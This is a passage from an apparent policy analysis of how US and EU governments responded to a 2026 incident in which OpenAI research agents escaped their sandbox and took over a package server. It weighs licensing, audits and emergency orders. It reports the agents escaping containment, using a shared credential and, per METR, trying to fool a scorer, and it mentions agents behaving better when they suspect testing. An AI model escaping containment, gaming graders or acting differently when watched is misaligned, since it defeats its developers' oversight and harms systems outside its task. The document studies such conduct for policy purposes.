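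Unless its terms provide otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model, so a developer can't evade it with a little retraining. A developer who retrains the model to remove the dangerous behaviour must also get the order lifted before using the new version. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift the order.

### State laws and the bill's progress

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among the clause's targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare existing laws. States would keep general laws that don't single out AI developers, so California could probably continue its consumer-protection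 suit against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also sue to collect some of the federal penalties.

Illinois has the most to lose from this clause on auditing, because SB 315 contains an audit requirement. A state audit can expose a weak safeguard but doesn't lead to a federal order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. If both requirements stood, developers might pay for two audits of much the same material, unless officials agreed to accept one report for both.

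The sponsors have narrowed their proposed limits on state law since June. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed a three-year ban on state rules for AI development. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft appeared soon after Illinois passed its bill. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Texas Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill narrowed the ban to three subjects. Trahan has since released a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues report leaves stronger state laws in place.

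The bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a tracking page last updated in September, shows only the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a Democratic co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add language on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident. On 16 September ten members of both parties, including both sponsors, urged House leaders to act on what they called "warning shots" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). H.R. 9925 was still not law in early December, and it lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

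The July text delays the requirements for frameworks, registration and outside verification, but not the emergency power. Even if Congress had passed the text on the day the sponsors introduced it, frameworks and registration would not have become compulsory until July 2027, and outside verification would have had to wait until a year after the first verifier got a licence.

### Rival bills

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would give the emergency power to Homeland Security instead. The department could order a company to shut down or slow a model in certain emergencies, and companies would need a "kill switch". Slowing a model is a useful alternative to shutting it down when hospitals or banks depend on it. Requiring a switch is also sensible, since an order does little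 if the company can't find and stop every copy. But OpenAI could already shut down its research model in July, and did so once it understood what had happened.

The Lieu and Moran bill would probably clash with the FRONTIER Act. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary's orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Homeland Security couldn't use a separate power on that ground unless the law creating it expressly referred to the Commerce provision. A single decision-maker makes sense, because a developer can't obey contradictory orders, but Congress would have to choose the department.

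Senator Mark Warner's bill would have independent bodies under the Federal Trade Commission vet companies that sell agents, which could include the accountants' software company. The bodies could check whether the assistant comes with sending switched off, keeps proper logs and resists a set of hidden instructions. They would not see what the firm's administrator changed afterwards. They would also have had little to examine in July, because OpenAI was testing its agents rather than selling them.

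Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, with a full licensing system and approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The cybersecurity reviews in the president's June order are officially voluntary (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026), but the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The remaining bill, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

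### The case for licensing

Licensing became a prominent proposal in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke licences. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and abilities spread quickly once other people can copy or imitate a model. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a regulator to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of models and even their development.

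Supporters favour licensing mainly because a developer would have to show that a model was safe enough before exposing other people to it. Without licensing, a regulator or a victim usually has to show afterwards that it wasn't. Proof beforehand matters most when the harm could be too large for any company to compensate. The threat of losing a licence may also worry a rich developer more than a fine would.

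The summer's incidents gave supporters new evidence. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". Their letter doesn't mention licences, but requiring a model to meet a government standard before anyone uses it would work much like requiring government approval.

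### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that a regulator could measure what a licence is supposed to guarantee. Neel Guha and colleagues raised this problem in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), which examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Even if 3,000 test agents all stayed in their sandbox, the true break-out rate could be nearly one in 1,000. A company that then launched 30,000 agents could see about 30 break-outs, or more if the test agents had behaved better because they suspected they were being tested.

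Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence could require things an inspector can check without predicting an agent's behaviour, such as a sealed test environment, working monitors and a named person with authority to stop a run. This is a good argument for licensing companies but a weaker one for approving models, because the regulator then has to judge the behaviour itself.

Licences can also protect the companies that already have them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate the market, and that falling training costs would make it hard to stop others from building similar models. Altman's support for the idea made some critics more suspicious. The FRONTIER Act's tiers spare small companies most of the expense, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer. The bill exempts small developers from audits but still requires them to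 report incidents, which is a reasonable compromise as long as dangerous models remain expensive to train.

Open models are a harder case, because withdrawing a developer's licence doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind a developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. They normally wouldn't reach someone unconnected to the developer who runs a copy at home, or many developers abroad. Opponents cite this against licensing in general, but it also supports requiring approval before release, the last point at which a regulator can control an open model. Requiring approval would delay useful open models, including those that outside researchers need for safety work.

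Delay can harm security as well. Defenders use powerful models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, and they can't use one that is waiting for approval. A safer version of an existing model might also have to wait. A regulator could let selected defenders use a model during its review. It could also agree in advance which updates need no new application, as the FDA does for some medical software. These exceptions would help, but each defender given early access would be another way for a dangerous model to leak.

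### Which powers could have applied in July?

If all five powers had been in force by spring 2026, registration would have put OpenAI's owners and contacts on file but would not have changed how it ran its tests.

An audit could have helped earliest. Before an agent first wrote to the package server on 20 April, an inspector might have noticed that supposedly isolated agents shared a credential and a server they could all write to. The inspector might also have found that OpenAI rarely monitored its models' reasoning during research runs. Finding either problem would not have required predicting anything about the model. But the inspector would have had to test the research systems as well as read OpenAI's policies, because the policies alone might have revealed nothing wrong.

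A requirement for approval before release would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, but a reviewer would probably have judged it with its cybersecurity filters on. Approval could have prevented the run only if the law had also required it before internal use. That rule would be much more intrusive because developers are always testing new versions of their models.

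A licence could have required OpenAI to stop a run whenever agents escaped and to find out why before restarting. Fear of losing the licence might have changed the 27 June decision to carry on. But the regulator could not have enforced the condition until somebody told it about the escape.

An emergency order would have depended on the same information. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would probably have required a report on the server takeover by 30 June. The Under Secretary could then have ordered an extra assessment, but the run could have continued while it was carried out. To stop the run, the Commerce Secretary would have needed to identify an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the takeover of an internal package server was weak evidence of such a risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises this mismatch between how much the government can see and how large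 an event must be before it can act.

OpenAI might also have escaped the order by using its opportunity to fix the problem. By 6 July it could have pointed to its repairs to the server, and an official could easily have accepted them two days before the agents got out again. The Secretary should accept a repair only if it deals with the model's behaviour as well as the software. After the intrusion, nobody knew whose agents were responsible until 20 July, so the Secretary would not have known which company to order. OpenAI had shut down the workloads by 23 July, so an order issued once the company was identified would have stopped them a few days sooner at most.

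A much smaller intervention with a lower threshold would have suited the events better. If agents escaped their sandbox, officials could order the developer to pause that run for a few days while a verifier examined the repair and the model. The FRONTIER Act already allows orders that cover only part of a model's use, so Congress would mainly need to lower the threshold. Companies might report fewer escapes if every report could halt their work. Congress could reduce that risk by exempting any developer that had already stopped the run and called in a verifier.

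## Which instruments do governments adopt after a major incident?

Congress would have to pass a law before officials could order a short pause of that kind, and legislatures often don't pass the law that would have prevented an incident, even after it happens. Governments usually start with powers they already have. When a new law follows, it is often a bill drafted before the incident, sometimes for a different purpose. The response to the Hugging Face break-in has fitted this pattern so far. EU officials have used enforcement powers that took effect in August on a schedule set two years earlier, while Congress has passed none of the main bills on frontier models.

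### What the research predicts

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. A disaster can open a *policy window*, a short period in which an advocate can bring the three together. Governments will tend to adopt a proposal already in circulation, because attention fades before anyone can work out a new one.

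Kingdon based the theory on 247 interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. Researchers have since applied it to hundreds of other cases, but a 2016 review by Michael Jones and colleagues found that they often defined its parts inconsistently. The theory also explains old laws better than it forecasts new ones, because once a law has passed, it is easy to say that a window was open.

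Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied *focusing events*, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he tracked how Congress responded to hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Attention usually rose after a big event, but policy changed more easily if an organised group was ready to press for something specific. The scientists and engineers who study earthquakes were such a group, but hurricanes had no comparable one. There is good evidence that attention rises after these events, but increased attention leads to legislation much less reliably.

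*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares what several countries did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. It finds no standard response. Governments tightened rules, reorganised agencies or changed very little, depending on their institutions, the interests involved and how people explained the cause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany set a date for closing its nuclear plants, while France kept most of its plants running. Congress passed a major oil-pollution law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, but it passed no comparable law on drilling safety after the much larger Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010.

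These comparisons are good evidence that a worse disaster does not reliably bring a stricter law. They are less useful for estimating how often an incident changes anything, because the book covers famous crises and leaves out the many smaller events that people forgot.

### Four incidents and the rules that followed

| Event | Rule | Delay | Did a draft exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide birth defects, reported widely in the US in July 1962 | Drug Amendments of 1962 | 87 days after the main US news story | Yes, a Senate bill from 1961 |
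| Three Mile Island reactor accident, March 1979 | Industry inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | About nine months | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, October 2018 and March 2019 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act | 26 months after the first crash, 21 after the second | Not for most of it |
| Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, May 2021 | Security directive for pipeline operators | 20 days | Yes, as voluntary guidelines |

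Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. The US largely avoided this harm because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept refusing to clear the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble when *The Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed a revised version of the bill on 10 October.

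The new law required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, although thalidomide was an effective sedative and its problem was safety. The law left out Kefauver's proposals to lower prices through patent reform. Other provisions were more relevant to the disaster, including tighter control of drug trials, since doctors had given American patients trial samples of thalidomide. The proof-of-effectiveness requirement shows that an old proposal can become law after an incident even when it addresses a different problem. The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Kennedy signed the law more than ten months after the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961.

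The Three Mile Island accident led the nuclear industry to inspect itself. A valve stuck open, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned about it, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island. After the accident, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams inspect each plant and compare it with the best in the industry.

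INPO could start within the year without a draft partly because it didn't need Congress. The utilities also had an unusually strong reason to police one another, because an accident at one plant could close all of them. Later, their shared insurer tied premiums to INPO's ratings. But self-inspection worked best with a regulator behind it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. The company replaced the plant's senior management only after the federal regulator found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant in 1987.

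The response to the 737 MAX crashes was slower. A law signed 24 days before the first crash had encouraged the FAA to leave more certification work to manufacturers. The 2020 act partly reversed this by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf and making manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. The act followed long investigations by Congress and several expert panels, so it addressed Boeing's relationship with its regulator as well as the faulty software.

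The pipeline directive was the fastest of the four. Colonial shut its fuel pipeline on 7 May 2021, and drivers in the south-eastern US soon queued for petrol. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) already had legal power to issue emergency directives without the usual public consultation. On 27 May it ordered operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and compare their security with previously voluntary guidelines. A second directive in July imposed detailed technical measures. Operators complained that many didn't suit their equipment, and a year later TSA rewrote the directive to specify results instead of methods.

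The two fastest rules were based on existing drafts, which supports Kingdon. But the power TSA already had was at least as important as its guidelines. Congress passed CIRCIA, the wider incident-reporting law, ten months after the attack, but its reporting duties still haven't taken effect.

### Equifax and the drafts that went nowhere

All four of these incidents led to a rule, so they can't show how often incidents lead to no rule. The 2017 breach at Equifax, a US credit bureau, helps correct for this. Attackers got in through a flaw in open-source software for which a patch had been available for two months, and stole personal data on about 147 million people.

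The Equifax breach met the theories' conditions for new legislation. The harm was enormous, the cause was easy to explain, and members of Congress had been introducing data-breach bills for more than a decade. Congress still didn't pass a general federal law on data security or breach notification, though in May 2018 it made credit freezes free as part of a law that mostly loosened banking rules. Regulators did more with powers they already had. New York extended its financial cybersecurity rules to credit bureaus, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle with federal agencies and the states.

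The bills failed partly because of a dispute over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws, and the same dispute has slowed the FRONTIER Act. Having a draft ready makes it possible to pass a law quickly, but doesn't make that likely while the draft's supporters disagree about which state laws it should override.

### Responses to the Hugging Face break-in

The table covers the main US and EU responses from July to early December 2026. Some also concern other incidents, including break-ins by Anthropic's models.

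| Instrument | Date | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and enforcement | 2 August | EU powers to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models begin, as scheduled | In force |
| | 10 August | EU procedural rules for testing models and imposing fines | In force |
| | 26 August | First reports of EU information requests to more than 30 AI companies | Opened |
| | October | EU information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins | Opened |
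| | 4 December | Reports that the EU is preparing formal investigations of both companies | Not yet opened |
| Standards | 4 August | White House reviews a framework for vetting models with companies | Voluntary |
| | 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed |
| | 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary |
| Liability | August to November | State investigations and lawsuits against OpenAI | Opened |
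| Audits, licensing and emergency powers | 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Proposed |
| | July | Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill | Proposed |
| | By 3 September | Warner's bill on vetting agent vendors | Proposed |
| | By 4 December | Schiff's MONITOR Act | Proposed |

Every binding power in the table comes from a law that predates the break-in. The state lawsuits, for example, rely mainly on old consumer-protection law. None of the new US measures is binding.

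### How far the EU has got

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them publicly, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Officials said at the time that they might follow up more formally. On 31 July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office and opening a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

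The enforcement powers took effect two days later. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists powers to demand documents, get access to a model for testing and require corrective measures. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, procedural rules followed on 10 August. They set out how the Commission appoints independent experts and how a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings before a fine.

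*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) described the August requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the act. The break-ins probably influenced the timing of the requests and some of their content. But the questionnaires also included questions about copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and the Commission would presumably have asked those anyway.

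The October requests were more specific. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. On 9 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape. The panel of 60 outside experts was holding a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents that day, according to the European Commission.

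The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December, although news reports have called this an investigation since October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

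If proceedings go ahead, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It is less clear whether the act's research exemption protects the companies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the act covers such research. Developers would learn from a decision whether the EU can regulate their internal testing.

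### Why Washington has been slower

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors published a 269-page discussion draft of a broader bill on 4 June, before OpenAI's admission in July, as *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reported. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the July bill as a stand-alone measure drawn from that draft. The break-in made the case for the bill much stronger, but probably shaped little of the original text.

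Another proposal predated the incident. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the federal AI standards centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The White House's August framework also had earlier origins, as it followed the president's June order on voluntary reviews of up to a month, according to Newsday. Forlini (2026) found that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the break-in had changed it.

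Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that 11 had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. By 4 December, 136 days had passed since OpenAI's admission, whereas the 1962 drug law was enacted 87 days after the news story that revived it.

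The political conditions in Kingdon's theory were missing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. According to Sabin, US officials at a G20 meeting in early September urged other governments to take a hands-off approach and avoid rules that could hinder profits. Birkland's work suggests another reason why political support for regulation was lacking. The break-in injured nobody and its main victim was a technology company, so few voters had a damaged bank account or a cancelled operation to complain to their representatives about.

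The White House chose self-regulation instead. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As with INPO, a group of companies has promised to submit to outside checks after an embarrassing failure. But INPO had its own inspectors, an insurer that came to charge more for poor ratings, and a federal regulator that could close a plant. The accord has none of these so far, although Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force, which would make it much more like INPO.

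The politics may change in January, when Democrats are due to take control of both chambers of Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### What would follow a worse incident?

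Suppose that in 2027 an agent failure stops an essential service for several days, or costs outsiders at least $100 million. The estimates below are judgements based on few cases. Congress passed new safety or security duties within a year of two of the five historical incidents, thalidomide and Colonial Pipeline. Because most of the five are famous for the rules that followed, the usual rate is probably well below two in five. Detailed bills already exist for AI, which raises the odds, but the president's opposition lowers them.

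| Scenario | Likely early official step | Chance of that step | Chance of a new federal law within a year | Confidence in the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a widely used connector | CISA orders federal agencies to patch or disconnect it within two weeks | 95% | 10% | High |
| One model misbehaves across many deployers | EU opens formal proceedings within six months | 75% | 25% | Moderate |
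| Agents escape from internal testing | EU opens formal proceedings within six months | 65% | 35% | Low |

"New federal law" here means a law that puts binding safety or security duties on AI developers or software makers. The chance that Congress would require approval before a model's release is below 10% in all three scenarios, because that is the most intrusive proposal and has the least support.

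The connector is the easiest case to forecast, because officials have handled many similar cases. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free logging tool that many companies' products contained. CISA issued an emergency directive about a week later. Congress held hearings but passed no law making software companies responsible for such flaws. A connector flaw would probably draw the same response, and the EU's 24-hour reporting duty would also apply if the connector falls under the Cyber Resilience Act. The most likely longer-term result is stricter purchasing standards.

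The forecast would change if the damage fell on one regulated industry. If a faulty connector stopped payments at several banks, for example, banking regulators could order changes, much as TSA did for pipelines. The forecast would also change if investigators found that the model had made a small flaw far worse, since the debate would then be about AI as well as patching.

If one model misbehaved across thousands of businesses, its developer would almost certainly act before any government. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it within days. The EU would have a stronger case than it has now, because the research exemption doesn't cover models on the market. It could order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but there is only about a 15% chance that it would, since the developer would usually have done so already.

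An incident with victims in many congressional districts would make a federal law more likely than the July break-in did. But a quick withdrawal of the model would reduce the urgency, and the developer could blame the permissions its customers gave the model. Evidence that the developer had known about the behaviour and released the model anyway might raise the chance of a law to 40%. If the model were open-weight and couldn't be withdrawn, legislators would more seriously consider requiring approval before release.

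The estimate for an escape from internal testing is the least certain, because the July incident is the only close precedent. A federal law is more likely here than in the other scenarios, because the developer would have nobody to share the blame with and the FRONTIER Act already contains rules on reporting, outside audits and emergency orders. The rules on reporting and audits would probably remain after negotiation, since they let a developer keep testing. The states could act sooner. There is perhaps an even chance that California, New York or Illinois would widen its definition of a critical safety incident within a year, because amending a law is easier than writing a new one.

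Two developments could change these estimates before any new incident. If the Commission decides that the research exemption covers the summer's break-ins, the chance of EU proceedings should fall from 65% to about 30%. If the president backs a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place, the chance of a federal law should rise from 35% to at least 60%.

### Acting too soon or too late

A government that legislates immediately may misunderstand what happened. OpenAI first said that its agents wanted the test answers. Thirty-six days later, on 26 August, METR reported that most of the agents were trying to fool a scorer. A law drafted in those weeks might have required developers to protect their answer keys, which would not have addressed the agents' main motive.

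*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that early design choices can shape policy for years because later systems develop around them, so early mistakes can last. It also argues that governments shouldn't wait for harm before acting, and can use modelling, tests and experience from other industries as evidence. California passed SB 53 a few months later without a disaster to prompt it.

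Scholars of financial regulation have argued about this problem since Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, five weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, found that research available at the time gave little support to several of the act's corporate governance rules. She recommends that laws passed in a crisis expire unless Congress reviews and renews them.

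John Coffee of Columbia Law School replied in 2012 that a crisis may be the only time when ordinary investors can defeat a well-organised industry. Once attention fades, companies lobby to weaken the rules, and an expiry date helps them because they only have to wait for the rules to lapse. The Equifax case supports Coffee's fear of delay. The pipeline directives give some support to Romano's approach, because TSA had to correct its rushed technical rules and the one-year limit on each directive allowed it to do so. But TSA didn't propose a permanent replacement until November 2024.

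For AI agents, the risk of acting hastily depends largely on the rule. An order to preserve logs, report escapes and pause the affected run does little damage if the first explanation of the incident turns out to be wrong, and investigators need the logs to correct it. Detailed rules about how developers must train or test a model are much riskier to write in the first month. *Policy Shock* recommends that governments prepare in advance to investigate crises, for example through a standing body like the NTSB. Such a body could have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to report on the cause before Congress sets permanent rules.

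The temporary order should then stay in force until officials replace it or publish reasons for ending it. That would meet part of Coffee's objection, because a company couldn't outlast the order by waiting. A long investigation would also burden developers, so the order should apply only to the kind of run that failed.
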